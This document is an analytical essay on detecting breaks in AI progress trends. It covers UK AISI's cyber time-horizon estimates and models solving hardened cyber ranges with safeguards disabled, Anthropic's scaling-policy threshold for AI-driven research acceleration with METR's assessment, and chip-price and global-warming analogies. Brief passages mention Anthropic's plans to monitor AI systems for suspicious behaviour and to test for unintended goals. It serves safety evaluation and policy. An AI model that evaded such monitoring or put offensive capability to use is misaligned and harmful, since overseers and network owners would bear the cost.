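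That interval excludes eight months, but the models added over the winter are not the only difference between the two estimates. AISI also moved the start date from early 2023 to late 2024, and it may have changed some task lengths, because the *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used only experts' estimates of them. Fitting the November data with the late-2024 start date would have shown how much of the change came from the start date, but AISI published no such fit.

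If both estimates are right, the horizon doubled only about once a year before late 2024. At the eight-month pace, it would have doubled about 3.5 times from early 2023 to mid-2025, and at the faster pace, nearly two of those doublings would have come in the last nine months. METR's horizons also grew slowly in 2023 and early 2024, so a change of pace is plausible.

Other cyber studies found similar rates. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers tests by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research, which involved ten professional security experts. Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The pace since 2024 is 1.7 times the pace since 2019, the same ratio as between AISI's two estimates.

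Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, notes that his earlier study found a doubling time of about five months, when AISI's estimate was eight. His evidence was rougher than AISI's because he gave models a single attempt at each task, relied heavily on AI assistance to estimate how long the tasks take humans, and took all of his longer tasks from hacking competitions. His best models had a 50% horizon of only six minutes, compared with over an hour on AISI's suite by mid-2025, so the two studies' growth rates are much closer than their horizons.

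### Two models above both lines

The two new models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the token cap.

Results this good make the horizon hard to estimate. The fitted curve has to show the task length at which success falls to 80%, and if a model hardly ever fails, the data can't put an upper limit on that length. AISI calculated its error bars by resampling the tasks and attempts 1,000 times, and for these two models the bars extend far upwards. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a chart whose scale runs to four days, eight times the length of the longest task.

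The lower end of the range matters more for deciding whether the models were above the trend. If Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was on the trend line with its 16-minute horizon, the trend would have reached about 42 minutes by mid-April at the faster pace, or 28 minutes at the slower one. Six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that kind. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's suite, a 61% success rate at eight hours implies an 80% horizon of about three hours.

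Even this cautious figure is more than four times the faster trend's forecast. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain Mythos Preview's result, although it could account for part of the gap. Errors in the estimated task lengths are a greater concern, because AISI has only a few human timings for the six longest tasks and its experts may have overestimated how long those tasks take. If they overestimated all six by more than fourfold, correcting the error would bring the three-hour figure down to the forecast.

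The two models came from different companies, so a peculiarity of one model's training is a less likely explanation. But both were tested on the same six long tasks, so any error in those tasks would raise both horizons. If several of the tasks depend on one skill, a model that acquires it could pass them all at once, and its horizon would jump even if its general ability had improved smoothly. AISI acknowledges that a larger set of long tasks could include ones that models find harder or easier.

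### Jump or kink

Both models date from April 2026, so they provide evidence about the level of the trend at that time but almost none about its slope afterwards. Statistical tests are also weak at the end of a series.

A jump fits somewhat better than a kink. If the horizon followed the 4.7-month trend until early February and was three hours in mid-April, then without a jump it would have had to double about every four weeks in between, which is hard to believe as a lasting pace. A jump of this size followed by a return to the 4.7-month pace would bring every later milestone forward by about ten months. If the pace also increased, the gap between the old forecast and actual progress would keep growing.

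The date of a model's improvement can also be unclear. AISI's May results for Mythos Preview came from a newer version than the one it first tested. The newer version completed two of AISI's simulated networks (cyber ranges): "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the April version was much better at developing exploits (working attacks on a weakness). Many of the benchmarks that people first used to compare the two models could hardly show this difference because scores were already close to the maximum.

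AISI concluded that it was too early to tell whether the two models represented a new trend. Testing stronger models on the existing suite would not settle the question, because they would also pass nearly all of its longest tasks. AISI needed longer tasks and said it was developing tougher evaluations.

### Why AISI accepted one faster trend but not another

AISI had better grounds for the February revision. It had several models spread over more than a year, and the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model it left out. This was also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculated from METR's software tasks. The arrival of reasoning models was a plausible cause of the change, and AISI used it as the start date for the new trend, although it chose that date after seeing the progress that followed.

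In May, AISI had two models from the same month, both near the limit of the suite, and named no comparable cause. A doubling time fitted through them would have depended mostly on how the analyst treated six tasks, so AISI was right not to publish one. A better forecast would have kept the 4.7-month doubling time but raised the line, because extending the old line would have meant treating both new results as errors.

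AISI's two decisions are consistent with each other, but its caution made it publish its estimates late. It had the 4.7-month estimate internally in February, and when it published the figure in May, two models had already exceeded that trend. Its advice that organisations should invest in basic security now depended less on the exact rate, because AISI based it on the horizon doubling in months rather than years.

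### An acceleration declared on a different test

In July 2026, AISI described the April results as "some of the largest jumps" in cyber ability since its testing began. The narrow suite was still useful for ranking weaker models. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, performed about as well on it as Claude Opus 4.6 had in February.

By December, AISI had concluded that progress had sped up. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a new cyber range that simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for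 much longer.

Before April, no publicly released model had completed The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra, released five months later, solved a much harder range, which makes it less likely that April was an isolated jump. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down".

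A single range has only one difficulty, so the result does not show how fast the horizon is now doubling. Steady improvement can also produce sudden success on a range. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and if a model had to get every step right, raising its per-step reliability from 90% to 98% would raise its chance of finishing from 3% to 52%. The move from no successes to a perfect record on Zero Energy could therefore reflect a fast but smooth trend.

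The test also differed from a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI disabled the models' safeguards, that no human defenders responded, and that a router misconfiguration made internal services easier to reach than AISI had intended. These conditions limit what the result implies about real networks, but they matter less for comparing models tested on the same range.

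cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that cyber progress in 2026 outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept revising them upwards. Revisions to an unbiased forecast should go down about as often as up, so this pattern suggests that AISI was extrapolating too slow a pace. But its newest tests would be slow to show a slowdown, since models with perfect scores cannot score any higher. Time and cost still separate them. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168.

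## Anthropic's test for a doubling of its own pace

AISI used its trend to advise organisations on security, but no rule obliged anyone to act when the slope changed. Anthropic's policy has a safety threshold that triggers extra precautions if AI has made the company's models improve twice as fast. In September 2026 Anthropic said the threshold had not been met. On 5 November METR used the company's internal data to estimate that the pace had about doubled. Five days later Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing what it expected from future models.

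### The wording of the threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards the company plans as its models become more capable, includes a threshold that can be met in two ways, quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its newest model is not close to doing. The second is a doubling in the pace at which Anthropic's models improve, so that one year brings the progress that would take two at the baseline rate.

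Anthropic compares its pace with both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help, so in practice the baseline is the faster of the two. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold if it either observes these conditions or expects them.

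Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models pursue unintended goals, and risk reports with outside review. Zinner does not list a pause in development among the consequences. The policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

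METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, from May 2026, criticised Anthropic's earlier argument for neglecting the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to the policy.

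### Two slopes and a movable date

Anthropic scores its models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then picks a date, fits one line to the scores before that date and another to the scores after it, and divides the second slope by the first. A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled.

Anthropic published such ratios in April, in the system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* gives the figures. If the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. If it is placed at Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

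The earlier slope is almost the same in both fits, so nearly all the difference comes from the later one. The data after Opus 4.6 covered only two months, and Mythos Preview largely determined the slope. A jump can produce ratios like these without any change of pace. Suppose Mythos Preview lay 5 points above an unchanged trend of 15.5 points a year. The pace would seem to have risen 1.9-fold measured from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, and 2.9-fold measured from Opus 4.6. If the old pace then resumed, the ratio measured from Opus 4.5 would fall to about 1.3 after a year. The word "sustained" matters in Anthropic's test because the effect of a single jump on the ratio fades, while the effect of a steeper slope lasts.

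The later slope also depends on which models are included. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.7 continued the earlier trend, and suggested that Mythos Preview gained from being larger. If so, including Opus 4.7 lowers that slope, but a fit to record-setting models alone excludes it.

The result also depends on which benchmarks the index includes. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that he could not get a clear explanation of why Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's differed. His best guess was that Anthropic's contains more programming and agent tasks. He thinks Anthropic's is the better one to watch, since those skills matter more for speeding up AI research. That mix would also make it more exposed to targeted training than Epoch AI's.

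### Below two, from July to September

In its August risk report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had been a key factor in keeping the faster trend going.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR calculated from figures in the private version of the report that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

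Claude Opus 5 came out later that month. Until 10 November, Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing said that the company had not designated any of its current models, which included Opus 5, as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 stated that the company's measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration in the pace of development". According to thezvi, the estimate at that point was a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Anthropic added that external testing was consistent with its conclusion, but that testing offers limited support. METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days to judge whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, and stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of the company's thresholds.

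### Why METR's figure is higher

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more evidence. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that earlier rate.

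The benchmark part of the estimate uses the same method as Anthropic's. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, reports a slope of about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 since, a ratio of 1.9 with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Anthropic's most recent figure had been 1.7x, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes the gap to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models in the assessment: Model 2, which finished training in July, Model 3, in August to September, and Model 4, in September to October.

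| Estimate | Latest models covered | New pace relative to old |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview system card, break at Opus 4.5 | April 2026 | 1.86 |
| August risk report, public version | 15 July | Below 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 15 July | 1.97 |
| Opus 5.5 system card | September | At least 1.5 |
| Haiku 5.5 system card | Without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| METR's assessment | Model 4, September to October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |

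All six estimates are compatible with a ratio between 1.5 and 2. METR's interval also contains both 1.7 and 2, so the data cannot show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The unreleased models matter more for judging whether the faster pace was a one-off gain at Mythos Preview. At 29 points a year instead of 15, the newest models are about 14 points above the old trend after a year. That is nearly three times the 5-point jump that could have explained the April figures, so a one-off gain is no longer a good explanation by itself.

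The choice of baseline causes more disagreement than the newest models do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR offers two explanations. If Anthropic trailed the leading developers in 2025, some of its rise since then is catching up, and 1.4 is closer to the truth. If other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, those models' scores overstated their real ability, making the old trend look too fast and the ratio too low.

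METR based its headline estimate on more than the index, but outsiders cannot check the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a defence of the redactions by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make its work harder to check, but argued that revealing what is causing the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

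### Computing power, staff or AI

A slope shows how fast scores rise but not why. Epoch AI's index sped up almost twofold in 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived, so a doubling can happen without AI doing much of the research. To attribute an acceleration to AI, an analyst has to measure the other inputs separately.

METR had the data to do some of this. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but is much less certain how much AI contributed. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the faster trend began.

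Speed-ups multiply, so a natural reading of the 80% figure is that AI contributes 80% of the doubling on a log scale. AI alone would then make progress 1.7 times as fast (2 to the power 0.8), and everything else would make it 1.15 times as fast. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also used 1.7 in its analysis of METR's report, according to Globaia. On this reading, AI alone had not doubled Anthropic's pace, but the policy only requires AI to account for a substantial part of the doubling. However, Anthropic's phrase for Opus 5.5, an "AI-attributable" doubling, could mean that AI must double the pace alone. At an 80% share, the total speed-up would then have to reach about 2.4x. Whether AI must double the pace alone matters more than the difference between 1.7x and 1.9x.

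Also, no one can observe what would have happened without AI. Anthropic said in August that AI had kept a faster trend going, which could happen without any break in the series. For example, if progress would otherwise have slowed from 29 points a year to 20 as easy improvements ran out, AI would be contributing 9 points a year.

Staff surveys cannot fill this gap. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview included a fourfold productivity figure, which Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* found hard to interpret. On a straightforward reading, the figure means the AI was worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they actually worked. By October, users of the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls that they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence.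 Anthropic's policy also distinguishes productivity from progress. The distinction matters because researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

### A threshold that takes effect late

A slope changes only after the research responsible has produced a model. The analyst then needs several more models to distinguish a steeper slope from a jump. METR dates the faster pace from October 2025, and Anthropic made its determination 13 months later. At METR's estimated pace, the company had by then made progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace.

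Demanding more certainty would lengthen the delay. METR's interval extends from about 0.8 to 1.5 times its estimate. With the same relative uncertainty, an analyst who waited until the whole interval was above 2 would act only when the estimate reached about 2.5x, while one who acted as soon as the interval included 2 would do so at about 1.4x. The second standard is easier to defend for a safety rule, because a false break would lead Anthropic to take some unnecessary precautions, while a missed one would leave it without the precautions it needs as its models improve at twice the usual speed.

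Anthropic's policy avoids part of the delay by letting the company act on expectations. In its stock market filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic said it did not think that model had met the threshold, though with some uncertainty. The statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. Ajeya Cotra of METR had gone further after reading the assessment and the policy, and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

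The requirement that acceleration lead to more acceleration depends on forecasts. METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Globaia describes two futures that fit the same data. If the pace has risen once and stays there, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the AI Futures Project's model forecasts four to five years of such progress.

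Outsiders cannot yet tell which of these Anthropic expects. It did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR lists forecasts for future models among the redacted material. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and its position relative to the policy.

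## Two older series in which a recent break was later judged

The data since 2024 cover too short a period to show whether AI's faster pace will last. Economists and climate scientists have had similar arguments about then-recent breaks in chip prices and global temperature, and there are now enough later data to judge some of those breaks.

### Chip prices sped up in 1994 and slowed in 2001

Economists often measure progress in computer chips by the price of a chip of a given quality, which has fallen for decades. Jorgenson (2001) reported that the decline sped up sharply in 1994. He traced this to tougher competition between chipmakers, which shortened the product cycle from three years to two, and warned that the faster decline "could be temporary".

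Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, tested the claim with data up to 2004. As far as they knew, earlier discussions had relied only on looking at charts. They could not rule out that errors in the price series accumulate, so they looked for breaks in the changes in log price instead of its level, using Bai and Perron's sequential search with at most two breaks.

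| Prices | Annual decline before 1994 | 1994 to 2001 | 2001 to 2004 | Breaks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microprocessors | 30% (from 1988) | 63% | 41% | 1994 and 2001 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 28% (from 1975) | 48% | 11% | 1995, and 2001 at the 10% level only |
| All chips | 23% (from 1975) | 47% | 28% | 1995, at the 10% level only |

The evidence is strongest for microprocessors, where the test statistic was 40.3 against a 5% threshold of 8.0. The price halving time fell from 23 months to eight, then rose to 16. Memory prices swing with gluts and shortages, which makes a break in their trend harder to detect. The statistic for memory chips was 8.6, only just significant, although the series had 120 quarterly readings.

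The 1994 break was therefore real, and the faster era lasted about seven and a half years. A forecaster who accepted the break in 1997 would have had the better trend for the next four years, but from 2001 the pre-1994 trend was more accurate. Over the following three years, microprocessor prices fell to 21% of their starting level. The faster trend implied 5%, which was too low by a factor of four, and the pre-1994 trend implied 34%, which was too high by a factor of 1.6.

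Technology had not changed as much as prices. Aizcorbe and colleagues split the price per transistor into the cost of making it and the manufacturer's markup. For memory chips, a fall in the markup explained most of the speed-up in price declines. For microprocessors, most of the speed-up came from neither, and they attributed it largely to better chip designs and buyers' willingness to pay for them.

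They also checked when manufacturers introduced finer production processes. A 30% reduction in the size of a chip's smallest features took about three years before 1993 and about two years afterwards. Miniaturization thus became 1.5 times as fast, while the decline in microprocessor prices became 2.8 times as fast on a log scale.

The check found no slowdown in technology in 2001. New processes kept arriving about every two years, and according to Intel's own figures, the production cost per transistor in its leading chips fell steadily from 1995 to 2005, by about 35% a year. Aizcorbe and colleagues concluded that only the mid-1990s break reflected a change in the pace of technology, and that this speed-up was smaller than prices suggested. Both breaks in microprocessor prices passed the statistical test, but the test could not show which of them came from technology.

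A later slowdown in the decline of chip prices probably came from how the prices were measured. The official US price index for chips barely fell in the years before 2015, although processors were still improving quickly. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, reports that Intel changed how it priced its processors at about the time the index slowed, and that the index's method no longer suited the new pricing. The index follows the price of the same chip over time, so it can miss improvements that buyers get by switching to a new model.

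### The warming pause that began in a hot year

From the late 1990s, global temperature seemed to rise more slowly, and commentators described a "pause" or "hiatus" in warming. They usually dated its start to 1998 or 2001, both unusually warm years. By 2015 scientists had published close to 50 papers on the pause, but few of them tested whether the trend had changed.

Cahill, Rahmstorf and Parnell (2015), in *Change points of global temperature*, fitted joined lines to four temperature records. Three breaks, around 1912, 1940 and 1970, gave the best fit in every record. They found no break in 1998, 2001 or any other year after 1980.

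They also checked that the test could have found a pause by replacing the data from 1998 to 2014 with 100 simulated versions in which warming had stopped completely. The test found a break after 1998 in 92% of them. This makes a complete stop very unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against a partial slowdown, which would be harder to detect.

*Global temperature evolution* (Rahmstorf, Foster and Cahill, 2017) showed how much the choice of dates had contributed to the apparent pause in warming. In HadCRUT4, a British temperature record, the warming rate fell from 0.17°C per decade in 1972–2000 to 0.03°C per decade in 2001–2014. If the earlier trend had continued, a 14-year period picked at random would have had less than a 2% chance of showing a rate that low.

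But the people who claimed a pause had picked that period because it was slow. Rahmstorf and colleagues therefore simulated 10,000 records from 1972 to 2014 with an unchanged trend and the same year-to-year variation. In 31% of them, at least one 14-year stretch warmed as slowly as 2001–2014 had. For NASA's record, the chance was 73%, compared with under 10% for a random period. These figures still understate the problem, because the 14-year length was also chosen after seeing the data.

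The evidence for a pause also depended on letting the trend line jump. With a jump allowed in 2001, Chow's test gave p-values of 0.06 for HadCRUT4 and 0.30 for the US government's NOAA record, before any correction for the choice of date. When the trend lines had to join, no record showed a change with even 80% confidence.

### How large a change the temperature record can reveal

By 2023, the hottest year on record at the time, the debate had moved from whether global warming had paused to whether it had surged. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, searched four temperature records through 2023 for breaks in the trend and found none after the 1970s.

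In the updated HadCRUT record, the best candidate for a break was 2012. Warming was 0.19°C per decade before it and 0.29°C after it, an increase of 53%, but the difference was only 1.5 times its standard error. The 5% threshold is 2.0 for a date fixed in advance. To allow for the search over dates, the researchers simulated 100,000 records without a break and took the largest value from each, which raised the threshold to 3.1. The rate after 2012 would have had to be 0.39°C per decade to reach that threshold, an increase of 107%. An increase of about 70% would have been enough for a date fixed in advance.

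A smaller change has to last longer before a test can detect it. The researchers calculated that if warming sped up in 2010, its rate would have to increase by at least 84% for the change to be detectable in 2024, 58% in 2030 and 39% in 2040. If it sped up in 2015, the minimum in 2024 would be 133%. Later data lower the minimum less if the change came early. For a speed-up in 1990, it falls only from 67% in 2024 to 55% in 2040, because only 20 years of the slower trend come before the change.

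Beaulieu and colleagues also fitted a model that treats the errors as independent, and found several breaks after 1970, including an acceleration in 2012. Later studies put the acceleration at nearly the same date, but this does not show that the method is reliable, because it would also detect breaks in many records that have none.

Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, then found the surge by reducing the noise. They estimated the effects of volcanoes, the sun's output and El Niño (a recurring warming of the tropical Pacific), and subtracted them from five records up to 2024. Tandon (2026), in *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*, reports that both tests gave more than 98% confidence in an acceleration in every record. The breaks fell between February 2013 and February 2014, and the rate rose from about 0.2°C per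 decade to between 0.34°C and 0.42°C. On the unadjusted records, the tests did not reach 95% confidence.

Rahmstorf and Foster were also two of the three researchers who found no acceleration in 2017. They wrote then that future data might show an acceleration beginning around 2014, but that the data so far did not. If the later result is right, their 2017 analysis, which used data up to 2016, missed a break that was three or four years old, as almost any careful test would have.

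Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, calls the new result's methods generally sound but notes that removing natural variation is uncertain and that the tests do not account for that uncertainty. Beaulieu told Tandon that the agreement among the five records was reassuring but that the acceleration might prove temporary. Robert Lund, another member of the 2024 team, was still unsure in March 2026 that warming had accelerated, according to Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

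The unadjusted data have since moved close to the threshold. Hausfather (2026), in *How not to detect warming acceleration*, fits joined lines to annual temperatures up to 2025 and finds a break in 2012, after which the rate of warming is 94% higher (0.35°C per decade, up from 0.18°C). Interpolating between the minimum increases that Beaulieu and colleagues calculated suggests that a break with 13 years of data after it needs an increase of about 90% to reach the threshold. Hausfather thinks warming has sped up, partly because air pollution that cools the planet has fallen, but he criticises a new paper that claims the acceleration is statistically significant, because its test would often find an acceleration in simulated records that have none.

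### Where AI series differ

In one respect, breaks are easier to find in AI series, because the quantities change quickly relative to their scatter. Global temperature varies by about 0.1°C from year to year, which equals five years of warming. If time horizons typically lie half a doubling from their trend, that scatter equals about three months of progress at METR's long-run pace. Frontier training compute typically scatters around its trend by a factor of five, or about one year of growth.

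Detection times therefore differ. In the invented series used earlier to explain the tests, an analyst needed about two years of readings to detect a 53% increase in slope. In the temperature record, detecting a 58% increase in slope takes about 20 years. The comparison makes breaks in AI trends look somewhat easier to detect than they are, because the two-year figure assumes a known break date and independent errors.

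AI analysts have far fewer data points. The temperature tests used 54 annual values since 1970, and the microprocessor tests used 72 quarterly ones, while METR's first trend had 12 frontier models. From the 54 temperature values, Beaulieu and colleagues estimated that the correlation between neighbouring errors was low, between 0.09 and 0.19. A dozen models are too few to give a useful estimate, so an analyst of AI trends has to guess how much to raise the threshold to allow for this correlation.

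AI measures are also less stable than temperature records. Separate groups maintain the five records, and the breaks Foster and Rahmstorf found in them lie within a year of each other. METR has changed its task suite more than once, and the Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's version of it show different recent trends. In this respect AI scores are more like chip price indexes, where a change in method or in how a company sells its products can look like a change in technology.

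Faster change may also mean shorter eras. The fast era in chip prices lasted long enough to give analysts 30 quarterly readings. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling of training compute lasted about five years, and the stall that followed lasted about three. An AI trend could therefore end soon after a test confirms it. Global temperature responds to slower causes, such as the build-up of greenhouse gases, but Beaulieu warns that even there a faster rate may not last.

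AI analysts have outside evidence about possible causes. Developers began using much more reinforcement learning around 2024, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model on a known date. Beaulieu and colleagues point out that a break is easier to detect when its date comes from independent evidence, but this helps only if analysts chose the date because of that evidence and not because of the scores.

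Chip prices give another reason for caution about such dates. The industry's technology roadmap at first put the shift to two-year cycles in the mid-1990s, which matched the break in prices. Its 2005 edition moved the shift to 1998, about three years after prices began falling faster, although the introduction dates of new production processes still suggested 1993 or 1994. Similarly, several fits place the speed-up in AI task length months before the first reasoning model. Records of how much reinforcement learning developers were doing at the time could help settle whether it caused the speed-up.

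## Fitting the whole series or only the recent part

A forecaster who accepts that a trend has broken still has to decide which data to fit. Fitting only the readings since the break excludes data from a pace that has ended, but a line through a handful of readings is imprecise. If the trend has changed only slightly, fitting the whole series can give better forecasts, because the gain in precision can outweigh the error from including older data.

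### Bias and variance

Readings from before a break pull the estimated growth rate towards the old pace, which biases the estimate. Dropping them gives each remaining reading more influence, so random errors move the estimate more, increasing its variance. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that even a forecaster who knows a break has happened can often forecast more accurately by including some data from before it.

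Pesaran and Pick (2010), in *Forecast Combination across Estimation Windows*, derived an exact formula for a simple case. A quantity grows by a fixed amount per step plus a random error, and the fixed amount changes once. If the forecaster averages n₁ steps from before the change and n₂ steps from after it, the expected squared error in forecasting the next step is

$$1+\lambda^2\left(\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}\right)^2+\frac{1}{n_1+n_2}$$

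The formula is in units of the random errors' variance, and λ is the change of pace divided by the typical size of those errors. The 1 comes from the next step's random error, which no forecaster can avoid. The middle term is the squared bias and the last term is the variance.

Suppose five steps have passed since the break and λ is 0.5. If the forecaster uses only those five, the last two terms total 0.20. Adding three older steps lowers the total to 0.16, while adding a very long history raises it to almost 0.25. If λ is 1, adding the three older steps makes the forecast worse, raising the total from 0.20 to 0.27.

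Old data help more when the change is small or few readings follow it. Pesaran and Timmermann also found that old data help more when errors are larger after the break than before it. That is a reason to keep the old data for METR's time horizons, where the newest estimates are the least certain, and to drop them for the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the oldest scores are the least certain.

Pesaran and Timmermann suggest fitting at least two or three data points per parameter, or four to six for a straight line. METR fitted its first 2024–2025 trend to six models, which is just enough by this standard.

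### Five readings against ten

The invented series used earlier to explain the tests has ten half-yearly readings, measured in doublings. A line through all ten has a slope of 1.20 doublings per half-year, and a line through the last five has a slope of 1.44. If the readings scatter around the true trend with standard deviation σ, the standard errors of these slopes are 0.110σ and 0.316σ, so the error on the recent slope is 2.9 times as large.

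Take 1.44 as the true current rate. The full fit is then too low by 0.24 on average, and the recent fit is right on average. The recent fit has the smaller expected squared error if

$$0.100\,\sigma^2 \;<\; 0.24^2 + 0.012\,\sigma^2$$

which holds when σ is below about 0.8 doublings. The readings in the series scatter by only about 0.15, so the recent fit wins easily. Comparing forecasts of the level instead of the slope hardly changes the limit, which is about 0.9 whether the forecast is for one year ahead or three.

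Soon after a break, the scatter has to be smaller for the recent fit to beat the whole-series fit. With four readings since the break, it has to be below about 0.66 doublings, and with three, below about 0.48. A scatter of half a doubling is realistic for AI measurements, so a forecaster with three new readings would do about equally well with either fit.

The table gives the typical error in the estimated slope for several choices of which data to fit, assuming the true rate rose from 0.94 to 1.44 just after the fifth reading.

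| Readings fitted | Scatter 0.15 | Scatter 0.5 | Scatter 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 3 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Last 5 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Last 6 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Last 7 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| All 10 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Including one reading from before the break never hurts here, and when the scatter is one doubling, it is best to include two. Fitting only the last three readings is the worst choice unless the scatter is small.

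These figures leave out an important source of error. They treat the break date as known, but the analyst chose it from the same ten readings. A search picks the date at which the two segments look most different, so the recent slope tends to overstate the change. If the true current rate were 1.30 instead of 1.44, the scatter would have to be below about 0.6 for the recent fit to do better than the fit to the whole series.

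Pesaran and Pick's calculations suggest that fitting only the data after a break works better when the forecaster knows the break's date. They compared a forecast from the post-break data with an average of forecasts from many different starting points. When the change was three quarters as large as the random errors, the post-break forecast was better if the forecaster knew the date, but worse if the forecaster had to estimate it with Bai and Perron's method. With an estimated date, the post-break forecast was better only once the change was as large as the errors.

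*Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (Boot and Pick, 2019) gives a test of whether a trend changed enough for the recent data to forecast better than the full series. This takes stronger evidence than the usual test of whether the trend changed at all. For a known break date in a long series, the 5% critical value rises from 3.84 in the usual test to 7.00.

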